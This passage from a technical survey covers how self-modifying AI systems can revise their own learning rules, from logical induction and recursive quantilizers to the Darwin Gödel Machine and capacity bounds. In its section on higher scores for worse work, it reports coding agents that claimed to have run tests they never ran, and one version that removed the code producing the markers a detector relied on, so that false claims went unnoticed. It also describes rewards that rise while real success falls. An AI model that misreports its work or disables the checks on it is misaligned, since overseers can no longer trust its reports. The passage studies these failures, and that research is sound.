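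Salib concedes that some AIs might fail to see the risk and that others might solve the alignment problem, after which they could improve themselves safely by their own standards. The best reply to him develops the second concession. An AI does not need to be certain that its successor shares its goal. Suppose it expects to make a million paper clips without a successor, and that a successor would make ten million if it shared the goal and none if it did not. An AI that maximizes the expected number of clips should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above 10 per cent, even though the risk of making no clips could be almost 90 per cent.

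For a small improvement, the AI would need to be much more confident that its successor shares its goal. If the successor would make only 1.1 million clips, the chance of a shared goal would have to be above 91 per cent. But small changes are also easier to check, and some, like adding a new rule to a mixture of predictors, don't have to change the goal. Salib's argument is therefore strongest against building a new and much more capable agent whose goals are hard to verify. It gives an AI less reason to refuse a limited change to its learning rule.

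## Logical induction and learning at every level, from 2016

An AI considering new code for itself may be able to read every line without knowing how well the code will perform. Suppose a candidate learning rule would take a week to run on last year's data, and the AI has to decide today. The code and the data already determine how many errors the rule would make, so the AI needs no further observations, only time to do the calculation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) showed how a computer can assign probabilities to the results of calculations it has not finished, including calculations about itself.

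### Thinking without new evidence

Someone might be unable to predict a computer's output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, or they may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the result. Thinking can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty, which Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate with a program that reports whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd.

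Conditionalization describes how to learn about the coin but not how to learn about the digit. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it is, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must be certain of the digit before calculating anything. Conditionalizing on a statement E that already has probability 1 changes nothing, since P(H | E) then equals P(H). An ideal Bayesian therefore never learns anything from a calculation. Real reasoners do learn from calculations, so they have to change their probabilities in some way that Bayes' rule does not specify.

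This also weakens a standard argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti pointed out that a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from anyone whose betting odds break those laws. But a bookmaker can do this to any bettor who has missed a single logical fact, so only someone who knew every consequence of their beliefs would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues set a standard that a reasoner with limited computing time can meet, which is that no bookmaker with limited computing time should be able to win an unlimited amount from the reasoner.

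### Probabilities as prices

In the model, every mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) for each sentence φ's share, and it has to buy and sell at that price. A price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.75. A slow process lists theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every sentence with a proof of at most n characters from the axioms of arithmetic. The reasoner tries to price sentences correctly long before the process reaches them.

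The bookmakers are *traders*, programs that use the prices to calculate how many shares to buy or sell. A trader is *efficiently computable* if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader's shares need a value even when nobody knows which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems announced so far and the basic rules of logic, such as the rule that exactly one of φ and not-φ is true. Each of these assignments is a plausible world. Let W(H_n) be the value, in plausible world W, of the cash and shares the trader holds after day n. The trader *exploits* the prices if, for some fixed b,

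W(H_n) ≥ −b on every day and in every plausible world, but W(H_n) has no upper limit.

A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. After that, each share costs 50 cents and is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profits grow without limit and the reasoner fails the test.

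A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process announces "φ or ψ", the twenty shares together are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market that pays out only when someone proves a sentence. Prices in the simpler market would measure how likely a sentence is to have a proof. When shares are valued in plausible worlds instead, an unprovable sentence can keep a probability above zero, and traders can profit by correcting the prices of φ and not-φ until they add up to $1.

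### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed must withstand infinitely many traders. It lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program does not produce a valid order within its limit, its trader makes no trade that day. On day n the algorithm considers only the first n traders on the list.

The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If an order could make a copy lose more than its budget in some plausible world, the algorithm shrinks the order. A copy with a $5 budget can risk only $1 more after losing $4, but can risk $25 after winning $20. The algorithm multiplies the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), then adds up the scaled orders of all the copies to form one combined trader, which can lose at most $2.

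Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot make a profit. Suppose only two traders buy and sell shares in a sentence. One values it at 90 cents and wants to buy 3 × (0.9 − p) shares at price p. The other values it at 50 cents and wants to buy 0.5 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. At 80 cents, the first wants to buy 0.3 shares and the second wants to sell 0.3, so their orders cancel. This price is an average of the two valuations, with three times as much weight on the first.

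Such a price might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. Take the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents", and a trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. This trader trades at every price and always profits. But a trader that buys 0.5 − p shares at a price of p dollars makes no trade at exactly 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only traders whose orders change continuously with prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees suitable prices for any finite set of sentences. The algorithm searches until it finds prices close enough to these that the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

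The combined trader gains less than $1, and the other copies together lose at most $2, so the kth trader's copy with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the third trader with a budget of $2, the limit is $96. A trader that could exploit the prices could also do so with some finite budget, which this limit rules out. Since every efficiently computable trader is on the list, none of them can exploit the prices.

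We can think of the traders as learning rules that compete for influence. As in a mixture, the rules that do well gain influence, because winnings let a trader place larger orders and move prices further. But a trader doesn't have to bet on every sentence. One may trade only in sentences about prime numbers, while another bets on patterns in the prices themselves. If sentences priced at 70 cents have turned out to be true only half the time, a trader that sells such sentences at 70 cents will make money until the price falls. This is Reichenbach's second-level induction, carried out in the same market as the bets about numbers.

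### What a logical inductor learns

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program proves it, though this may take far longer than n days. A trader can wait until a share in "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" costs less than 99 cents, buy it, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. If such bargains kept appearing, the trader would exploit the prices. So for large enough n, the reasoner must price the nth sentence above 99 cents by day n, and the same argument works for any price below $1. In general, if φ₁, φ₂ and so on are theorems that a program can write down efficiently, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, however long their proofs are. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

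A logical inductor can also recover from unjustified certainty. Under conditionalization, a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero. In the market, a trader can exploit a price near zero for a sentence that the axioms do not refute. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price approached zero, the trader would collect unlimited shares for its dollar, and in some plausible world each would be worth $1. The price of any such sentence must therefore settle above zero, even if the reasoner mistakenly sets it to zero on some days.

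The same method can predict observations. If the language contains symbols that the axioms don't constrain, those symbols can represent the data. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for some positive constant C, the limiting prices then give every finite sequence at least C times its probability under Solomonoff's universal mixture. No computer can calculate these limits or Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, but a computer can calculate the prices for any given day.

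### Knowing and trusting its own beliefs

Because its prices are computable, a logical inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be any sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and let a and b be two probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any efficiently computable margins δ_n that shrink to zero, there are errors ε_n that also shrink to zero, such that

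if a + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b − δ_n, then P_n("a < P_n(φ_n) < b") > 1 − ε_n.

If P_n(φ_n) lies outside the interval by more than δ_n, the reasoner gives the same claim a probability below ε_n. It therefore learns what its own probabilities are, to within a shrinking margin. Christiano's system had a similar property, but no computer could calculate its probabilities.

The margin prevents contradictions. Let χ_n be the sentence "P_n(χ_n) is less than 0.5". As with Putnam's diagonal sequence, the reasoner never learns to predict these sentences, but its probabilities converge to 0.5, so it doesn't become confident and wrong. If 0.8 replaces 0.5, the probabilities converge to 0.8. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and to such a trader it looks 80 per cent likely to be just below.

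The results about trust concern the reasoner's later beliefs. Let f(n) be some day after n, and let E_n be the reasoner's expectation on day n. Then

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)],

where ≈ means that the difference goes to zero as n grows. Suppose the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.4 today and is sure that by next week it will have moved to either 0.9 or 0.15. It must then give 0.9 a chance of about one in three, since 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.4. If it predictably expected its probabilities to rise, a trader could buy today and sell next week.

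A further theorem says roughly that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

For example, suppose a reasoner now gives φ a probability of 0.3. Its probability for φ, conditional on later giving φ more than 0.95, is still at least about 0.95, because it expects that it would change its mind only for a good reason. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) counts this strong self-trust among the main results.

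The rough version is false for self-referential sentences. If φ is "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5", then a later probability of 0.5 or more would make φ false. The exact theorem therefore replaces the condition P_later(φ) > p with a quantity I_n. This is 1 if the later probability is clearly above p_n, 0 if it is not above p_n, and something in between if it is only just above. The theorem is

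E_n[1(φ_n) × I_n] ≳ p_n × E_n[I_n],

where 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero. The reasoner can then trust its later beliefs in general without trusting them about a paradox.

Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding trust for an agent that relies on proof. A logical inductor can also learn to trust a proof system. If the system is consistent, then for any computable function f, the inductor becomes confident by day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols. It never becomes certain that no such proof exists at any length. Confidence about proofs of limited length may be enough for an AI that has to approve a successor like the one driving the rover, since any real successor will use only such proofs.

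But the theorems about later beliefs apply only while the same algorithm keeps running, so they do not cover an AI that replaces it with a different learning rule. The AI could still judge the new rule by its record. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. As the reasoner verifies more of these claims, it starts to believe new ones before it can check them. An AI could treat a new rule's forecasts in the same way, provided that it can eventually check enough of them and that the rule does not start to behave differently once installed.

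### What stays fixed, and how slowly it learns

As traders win and lose money, a logical inductor can change almost any of its opinions about how to reason. But the list of traders, their starting weights, the limits on their computing time and the way the algorithm sets prices stay fixed. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter time limit, such as n² steps, would make the reasoner faster but less capable.

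The order of the list matters, just as the choice of machine does in Solomonoff's theory. A useful trader in position 100, with a budget of $1, starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹. The algorithm guarantees only that this trader wins no more than 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, so the prices it could correct may stay wrong for an extremely long time.

The criterion itself places no limit on mistakes over any finite period. If someone replaced the prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the reasoner would still count as a logical inductor. A regret bound, by contrast, gives a limit after each round.

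Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computer can produce a table that lists, for every provable sentence, the day after which its price stays above 99 cents, and likewise for every other price below $1. With such a table, a program could decide whether any sentence φ has a proof by searching for a proof while watching the price of φ. If φ is provable, the search eventually succeeds. If not, the price settles somewhere below $1, so the program eventually sees it below a level that, according to the table, it should have passed for good. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for every sentence.

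The algorithm is also very slow. To check a set of prices for m sentences, it may have to consider 2^m combinations of truth values, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred sentences. It does not choose which questions to work on, so an AI that had to decide today about its new code could not make the algorithm work on that question first. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

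### Evidence that may be wrong

Garrabrant and colleagues had built on Abram Demski's work on probabilities for logical sentences. In his essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski argued more generally that a rational agent need not change its beliefs by conditionalization. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that evidence can change our probabilities without making anything certain.

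Suppose a person labels a blurry photograph as 90 per cent likely to show a cat. In a *Jeffrey update*, the learner sets its probability for "cat" to 0.9, whatever it was before, and adjusts its other beliefs to match. With *virtual evidence*, the person supplies only the strength of the evidence, such as 9 to 1 in favour of a cat. A learner that began at 0.5 then moves to 0.9, but one that began at 0.2 moves only to 0.69. Under both methods, later evidence can overturn the label, which would be impossible if the learner had conditionalized on "this is a cat".

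If belief can change in so many ways, an agent needs to know which changes to trust. Demski's radical probabilist trusts its later beliefs only if they result from a process of reasoning that it considers sound. An AI would have reason to believe φ now if it expected more thinking to raise its probability for φ to 0.95, but not if it expected a memory fault to change the probability to that value.

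Demski considered a system that could also be uncertain about whether to treat logical induction as the final account of sound reasoning, and about how to judge that choice. The alternative is to build logical induction into an AI permanently.

### Learning without a trusted top level

Demski's *Learning Normativity* (November 2020) uses language as its main example. Children learn correct English from adults whose speech contains mistakes and whose explicit grammar rules are incomplete. Copying the adults' speech would copy their errors, and their corrections are not a perfect standard either. Children still learn to tell correct usage from mistakes, and some eventually write better than their teachers.

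Demski wanted an AI to learn from feedback of this kind. Any single piece of feedback may be wrong, so the system should be able to discover, for example, that its trainer's labels are worse just before lunch. It should also be able to revise its understanding of what feedback means, since people who call something "weird" often mean it is unusual but sometimes mean it is bad.

The same problem arises one level up. If designers cannot write down what people value, they can have the AI learn it, but then they have to specify how the AI should learn. They could have it learn that too, but this requires another specification. Demski thought each step brought some benefit, and proposed learning at all the levels together. Since there would be infinitely many levels, the system would have to apply what it learned at one level to the others. For example, Occam's razor is useful at almost every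 level.

People also need to be able to correct how the system reaches its answers. Demski asked for feedback on the whole process, including every part that can adapt. A supervisor that adjusts the answering component in response to criticism would not be enough, because nobody could correct the supervisor in the same way.

An ordinary mixture does not learn well from this kind of feedback. Suppose two related hypotheses have probabilities of 0.2 each and an unrelated one has 0.6. A person inspects one of the related hypotheses, finds that its method is deceptive, and deletes it. Rescaling the remaining 0.8 to 1 raises the remaining related hypothesis to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the unrelated one to 0.75. The deletion has made the remaining related hypothesis more probable, although the discovery was a reason to distrust it. In Solomonoff's mixture, the related hypotheses could be programs that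 begin with the same code. A trainer who relied on deletion would have to find every bad program separately.

A designer could add a rule that cuts the weight of a deleted hypothesis's relatives by, for example, 60 per cent. The surviving relative's weight would then fall to 0.08, or about 0.12 after rescaling. But someone has to decide which hypotheses are related and how large the cut should be. If the system cannot learn that these choices were mistaken, the new rule is a top level exempt from revision. Adding another level to a Bayesian mixture would not help, because the levels collapse into one mixture that still conditionalizes from a fixed prior.

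### Recursive quantilizers

To show that his requirements were not outright impossible, Demski sketched a system built from *quantilizers*. A quantilizer has a value function, which ranks possible actions, and a safe distribution, from which a random choice is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It chooses at random from the best-ranked fraction q of the safe distribution, rather than always taking the top-ranked action, because the value function may be flawed. With q = 1 per cent, for example, it might generate 1,000 plans, keep the ten with the highest rank and pick one of those. If the safe distribution has a probability c of producing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's probability is at most c/q. In this example, a risk of one in 10,000 would rise to at most one in 100.

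Demski's *recursive quantilizer* also uses quantilization to choose the value function, the safe distribution and q. Each candidate is a program that can supply all three, as well as an answer to whatever question the user has. The system draws three candidates from a distribution D. It takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and q from the last, and uses them to select a new candidate. If Q stands for this operation, Demski wants a *stationary distribution*, which satisfies

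D = Q(D, D, D).

Another round of selection would leave such a distribution unchanged, so the same distribution can be used at every level. A person could give feedback on an answer, on a value function, or on how one candidate evaluates another's code, and all of this feedback would be evidence about the same candidates.

Many distributions can be stationary, including useless and dangerous ones, so the designer has to steer the system towards a good one. Demski did this by having the system learn which initial distribution to use. When someone criticises a candidate, the system lowers the probability of the initial distributions that tend to lead to it.

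He saw two main faults in the design. The system used a fixed rule to translate feedback into changes of probability, so learning to interpret people better would not change how it responded to them. The initial distribution was also difficult to correct. A malicious program in it could select innocent-looking successors with subtle flaws and then disappear, so criticizing that kind of program in the final distribution would have no effect. People could delete it from the initial distribution, but the system would not generalize from the deletion.

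*Recursive Quantilizers II*, which Demski published the following month, tries to repair both faults. People supply the first safe distribution and the first value function, which applies their feedback literally. Candidates that pass the first round judge others in later rounds, and are supposed to interpret the feedback more intelligently. Human feedback therefore always affects the result, even if later candidates conclude that people did not mean it literally. Demski also wanted training to continue while people added feedback, which is riskier because a system that had gone through many rounds with too little feedback might become so sure people were mistaken that it ignored any further feedback.

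Demski already doubted quantilizers, because each round may multiply the limit on risk by 1/q. If the original risk is one in a million and q is 10 per cent, the limit reaches 1 after six rounds and guarantees nothing. He thought later rounds might become safer if the system got better at recognising catastrophes, but he could not show that it would improve fast enough.

Randomness is another problem. According to Demski, a bad value function or a bad safe distribution is enough to make the next candidate bad, and nothing in the design necessarily corrects this. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates are bad, and a new one is bad if either of the two independently chosen candidates supplying these parts is bad. Each round then changes the proportion of bad candidates from x to 1 − (1 − x)². It rises to about 2 per cent after one round, 4 after two, 72 after seven and more than 99.9 after ten. If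 one good candidate were enough to correct a bad one, the proportion would instead fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent in a single round. The system therefore has to start with candidates good enough to correct one another's mistakes, so the designer's first choice matters a great deal even though the system can later revise every part of it.

### Whether anything constrains a system that can revise everything

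A reader of Demski's essays saw a contradiction in the project. The reader argued that finding a stationary distribution requires a formal system with assumptions, which the AI cannot change while working within that system. If the AI could revise everything, it would have only physical limits, and no principle of rationality would constrain what it became.

Demski replied by comparing his proposal to a programmable computer, whose hardware is fixed but puts few constraints on the programs it runs. Solomonoff induction can also learn from a wide range of programs, but it can never learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to choose between them. Demski wanted a fixed mechanism that could learn any way of selecting hypotheses.

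This reply is a concession that something stays fixed. But the fixed part provides little of the protection it might, because a computer will run a harmful program just as well as a useful one. The system's good behaviour has to come from its starting state and the feedback it receives. The reader accepted that people cannot step outside the learning their neurons do, whatever they believe about it, but noted that we may want an AI to consider changing its hardware too.

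In the discussion of *Learning Normativity*, another participant suggested starting with an AI that assumes people are trying to tell it something. The AI could treat its own source code as one of their messages. If the code contained an error that left most of the system intact, the AI might recognise the mistake and do what its designers had meant. Demski worried that this would build in one particular model of communication that the AI might not be able to outgrow. The participant largely agreed, adding that there was essentially no theory to show that the AI could outgrow it.

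Demski later returned to logical inductors in an essay, *Complete Feedback*, where he proposed letting an AI's trainers add any trader to the market. If they distrust an existing trader, they can add one that calculates that trader's orders and places the opposite ones. Unlike deletion from a mixture, this can apply to a whole family of traders at once, if the trainers can write a program that recognises the family. In *Judgements*, from 2025, Demski argued for treating predictions and evidence as the same kind of thing. In a market, both can be bets.

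The trainers would still have to decide how much money to give their traders. With unlimited money, a trader could hold a price wherever the trainers wanted it, even if they were wrong. If the budget were fixed, a trader whose bets kept failing would lose its influence, and the AI could then overrule its trainers on questions where they were right but no proof or observation had confirmed it yet.

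## Systems that edit their learning procedures and test the result, from 1997

In 1997, Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering published the *success-story algorithm*, which lets a program change its own learning rule without first proving or estimating that the change will help. The program makes the change, keeps running, and later restores the old code unless rewards have come faster since the change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, traces the method to work he published from 1994 onwards.

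Before each change, the program stores the time, its total reward so far and the code it is about to overwrite. These records form a stack, with the latest on top. Let R(t) be the total reward by time t, and let v₁, v₂, …, v_k be the times of the changes still in force. At each checkpoint the program requires that

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < … < (R(t) − R(v_k))/(t − v_k).

The first fraction is the average reward per step over the program's whole life, and each of the others is the average since one of the changes. If the averages do not keep rising from left to right, the program undoes the latest change and checks again, until the remaining changes pass.

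Suppose a program earns 100 units of reward in its first 1,000 steps and then makes change A. By step 2,000 it has 300 units, and it makes change B. By step 3,000 it has 450. Its average reward per step is 0.15 over its whole life, 0.175 since A and 0.15 since B. The average is lower since B than since A, so the program undoes B. It keeps A for now, but A has to pass the same test at every later checkpoint.

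The program could also change how it changed itself. It chose its instructions at random from a table of probabilities, and some of those instructions altered the table. A modification could therefore make later modifications more frequent or different in kind.

This is an induction about learning rules from their record, like Reichenbach's, but each change gets only one trial, and the program has no measure of what would have happened without it. If the environment doubles the reward for the same behaviour just as the program makes a change that cuts its efficiency by a third, rewards still rise by a third and the change stays. If the environment reduced its rewards instead, the program might undo changes that were helping. The stack also restores only code, so it cannot recover data that a bad rule has deleted.

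### What recent systems may edit

Ren and colleagues describe a modern AI agent as a *foundation model* inside a *scaffold*. The foundation model is a large neural network that many applications can use, and the scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. An agent can improve itself by changing either part. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo, but the gains from changing the network's weights carry over to many tasks.

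Scaffold edits don't change how the network is trained, but some change how the agent learns. For example, an agent that starts keeping notes on its failed experiments and reading them before the next one will respond differently to the same evidence, even with the same weights.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold and tests the result, whereas a Gödel machine would need a proof that the edit was an improvement. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, has that agent change its own code, and scores the new version on programming problems. Working versions join the archive even if they score lower than their parents, since their descendants may do better. The best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to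 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

The foundation model's weights never changed, so these gains came from better tools and ways of working, such as improved file editing and a step in which the agent reviews its own attempts. Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions, and both did worse. One had the original agent write every change, so gains in coding ability could not improve later edits. The other kept no archive and always built on the latest version. The first comparison is some evidence that the system became better at improving itself as well as at the test problems.

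In other work the learning rule itself improved. According to Ren and colleagues, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggested in 1991 that a network's learning rule could have adjustable parameters, so that a program could learn the rule. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), they used the experience of many simulated agents to train a network that determines how an agent updates itself. The rule they found beat existing rules on a standard set of Atari games and also did well in environments that were not used to discover it. These agents had no prompts or tools to improve, so the gain came from a better learning rule.

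In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, Jaiswal (2026) tested whether language-model agents can learn how to do research on learning. The agents propose a change to how another model trains, run the experiment and revise the code based on the result. Jaiswal gave them six machine-learning tasks, with at most ten minutes for each training run, and compared agents that kept notes across tasks with agents that did not. Each condition had 40 attempts. The notes helped on four tasks, made almost no difference on one and hurt on one. Jaiswal calls these results preliminary. If notes were as likely to hurt as to help, they would still help on at least four of the five tasks with a clear difference about 19 per cent of the time.

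While working on a small language model, the agents learned to make the model bigger first and only then slightly relax the measures that stop it from memorising its data. They carried this lesson over to an image classifier but applied it to a different measure, so the lesson resembled one of Goodman's overhypotheses, a belief about how such problems usually behave. Baxter's theorem would support this kind of transfer only if the new task came from the same environment as the old ones.

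| System | What it may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Success-story program | Its table of probabilities, including those for self-modification | The reward, the stack and the test for keeping a change |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools, prompts and control code | The foundation model, the archive's rules and the test problems |
| Oh and colleagues' learned rule | How an agent updates itself | The procedure that searches for the rule, and the games' rewards |
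| Jaiswal's research agents | Another model's training, and notes about it | The measures of success |

### Higher scores for worse work

Jaiswal's agents also worked on training simulated robots, where the reward a robot learns from can differ from the measure of its success. In one task, a robot arm had to insert a plug. Adding a phase in which the arm pushes the plug all the way in raised the peak rate of complete insertions from 0.78 to 1.17 per cent, and the rate of attempts that succeeded or very nearly did, late in training, from 7.4 to 14.1 per cent. A deeper push then raised the reward further but lowered both success rates, so an agent that judged its changes by reward alone would have kept the deeper push.

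The problem was visible in the separate measures, although the one for complete insertions was weak. Rates of 0.78 and 1.17 per cent correspond to two and three successes in 256 attempts, so the apparent 50 per cent increase may have been one extra insertion. In another task, picking up a nut, the success rate peaked at high values during training but did not stay there, and the robot did not match those peaks when it ran without random variation in its actions.

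The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had not run. Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce these false claims, and scored it with a function that looked for markers in the record of tool use. The scoring function was fixed, but one version scored highly by removing the code that produced the markers, so the function no longer detected false claims.

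An older system avoided this problem by relying on a person. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving heuristics as small programs that it could write, modify and test. Ren and colleagues report Schmidhuber's criticism that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who judged the output and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. A person can notice when a rule has started to raise the score without helping with the task, but cannot check thousands of edits a day.

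### How much an agent may enlarge its hypothesis class

An agent that tries enough changes will find some that pass by luck, even if it tests each one on separate data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) argue in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that whether a self-modifying agent can still rely on its data depends on the *capacity* of the hypothesis classes it can reach.

They measure capacity by the *VC dimension*, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points that the hypotheses in a class can label in every possible way with 0s and 1s. For example, hypotheses of the form "1 if x is greater than k, otherwise 0" can give a single point either label. But no choice of k gives the smaller of two points a 1 and the larger a 0, so the capacity of this class is 1. If the label is instead 1 wherever a polynomial of degree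 d is positive, the polynomial can cross zero up to d times, and the capacity is d + 1.

A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 points, even labels from coin tosses. Matching them is no evidence that the polynomial will predict the next toss.

The guarantee is that, for any tolerance ε and any small probability δ, some number of examples is enough to bring the learner's error within ε of the best in its class, with probability at least 1 − δ. It is called *distribution-free* because it holds whatever process generates the data, as long as the examples are independent and all come from that process. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if a single finite number K limits the capacity of every class the agent can reach. A class is reachable if the agent's own decision rule could lead it there through a series of edits.

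For the "if" direction, they use a standard result. In a class with capacity at most K, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis has a true error that differs from its error on n examples by at most about

c √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where c is a constant. The learner picks the hypothesis with the lowest error on the sample. Its true error can then exceed the best in the class by at most twice this amount. The limit shrinks to zero as n grows, and K does not depend on which edits the agent makes, so one sample size suffices for all of them.

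For the "only if" direction, suppose that no finite K exists. Then for any number k, the agent can reach a class with capacity at least k. This class can label some set of k points in every possible way. If a coin toss decides each label, some hypothesis in the class gets every label right, but a learner that has seen half the points has no information about the labels of the other half. By a classical theorem, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to at least k/ε. So for any sample size a designer fixes in advance, the agent can reach a class that needs more examples.

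With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, an agent with a capacity of 10 (polynomials of degree 9, for example) needs about 5,200 examples to bring the limit on the difference down to 0.05. If it then raises its capacity to 1,000 without collecting more data, the limit rises to 0.44, and the agent needs about 401,000 examples in total to bring it back to 0.05.

The theorem's condition has to bound the capacity of everything the agent might adopt, taken together, which its wording does not make clear. Bounding each class separately is not enough. If every class the agent can reach contains exactly one hypothesis, each class has capacity 0, the lowest possible. But if the agent can move to any such class after seeing its data, it can choose a hypothesis that matches all 100 of its examples and is wrong about everything else. Wang and colleagues exclude this case in the proof by assuming that all the classes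 lie within a single family whose own capacity is at most K.

### Which changes affect the guarantee

Wang and colleagues apply the same condition to other parts of an agent. Changing a neural network's architecture affects the guarantee only by changing which functions the network can represent. The guarantee survives a change of training algorithm if the class of functions has finite capacity and the new algorithm still finds a hypothesis with nearly the lowest error on the sample, but no algorithm can provide it for a class with infinite capacity. Moving to a different computer does not affect the guarantee if each machine can simulate the other.

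Losing memory can, however, stop an agent from learning. Suppose an agent that learns thresholds on the whole numbers moves to a machine with only eight bits of lasting memory. The machine has 256 possible states, so the agent can end up with at most 256 different thresholds. If the true threshold falls between two of these, and most of the data do too, more examples will not help. The agent can no longer learn the class of thresholds, even though the class still has capacity 1.

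Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will destroy their own ability to learn. These agents gain utility from fitting their data and get a bonus for greater capacity, and they can always make an edit that adds capacity while fitting the data perfectly. Each such edit provably raises utility at once, so the agents keep making them. The result depends on the bonus, which is an odd thing to give an agent, and on the agent considering only the immediate gain. A Gödel machine instead compares the whole future with and without a change. Wang and colleagues reply that the boundary beyond which learning can fail exists even without the bonus, since any agent free to add capacity could cross it. But this doesn't show that an agent without the bonus would cross it.

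### Two gates

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent stay within the boundary by accepting an edit only if it passes two tests. The new hypothesis must belong to a family with capacity at most K(m), a limit that may grow with the number m of training examples. It must also reduce error on separate validation data by at least 2ε_V + τ, where ε_V is the largest likely difference between true and validation error for any member of the family, and τ is the improvement the designer wants to guarantee.

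The margin contains ε_V twice because chance may have flattered the new hypothesis and penalised the old one. If R is the true error and V the validation error, then

R(new) ≤ V(new) + ε_V ≤ V(old) − ε_V − τ ≤ R(old) − τ.

Suppose K is 10 and the agent has 20,000 validation examples. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05 again, ε_V is about 0.025. If τ is 0.01, an edit has to lower the validation error by about 0.061. An agent with an error of 0.30 will therefore almost certainly reject a better rule whose true error is 0.26.

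Every accepted edit reduces the true error by at least τ, which also limits how many edits can be accepted. If the lowest achievable error is 0.10, Wang and colleagues' formula allows at most 20. The actual limit is four, because each edit must also reduce the validation error by 0.061.

The agent can use the same validation data for any number of proposals because ε_V covers the whole family at once. This is an advantage over ordinary testing, where each further attempt adds another chance of passing by luck. The guarantee holds only if the designer fixes the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation data. An agent that could adjust K after seeing which edits failed would lose it.

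The data requirement is the main obstacle for large networks. For a common type of network with W weights, one standard estimate of capacity is proportional to W log W. Taking the constant as 1, a network with a billion weights has a capacity of about 21 billion. Bringing ε_V down to 0.05 would then take roughly 8 trillion validation examples. Yet large networks often predict well with far less data than such estimates imply. Wang and colleagues accept this for a single network, but argue that an agent that keeps expanding its capacity accumulates risk over many edits. That is plausible, though their theorem does not show how fast the risk grows for the data and networks people use in practice.

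Their experiments are small. In the main one, a program predicted yes-or-no labels, 35 per cent of which were flipped at random, using polynomials of increasing degree, up to degree 30. It had 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and 1,000 test examples. With the two gates, the program accepted a few early increases in degree and then stopped. Under looser rules, it kept adding terms, and its test error rose.

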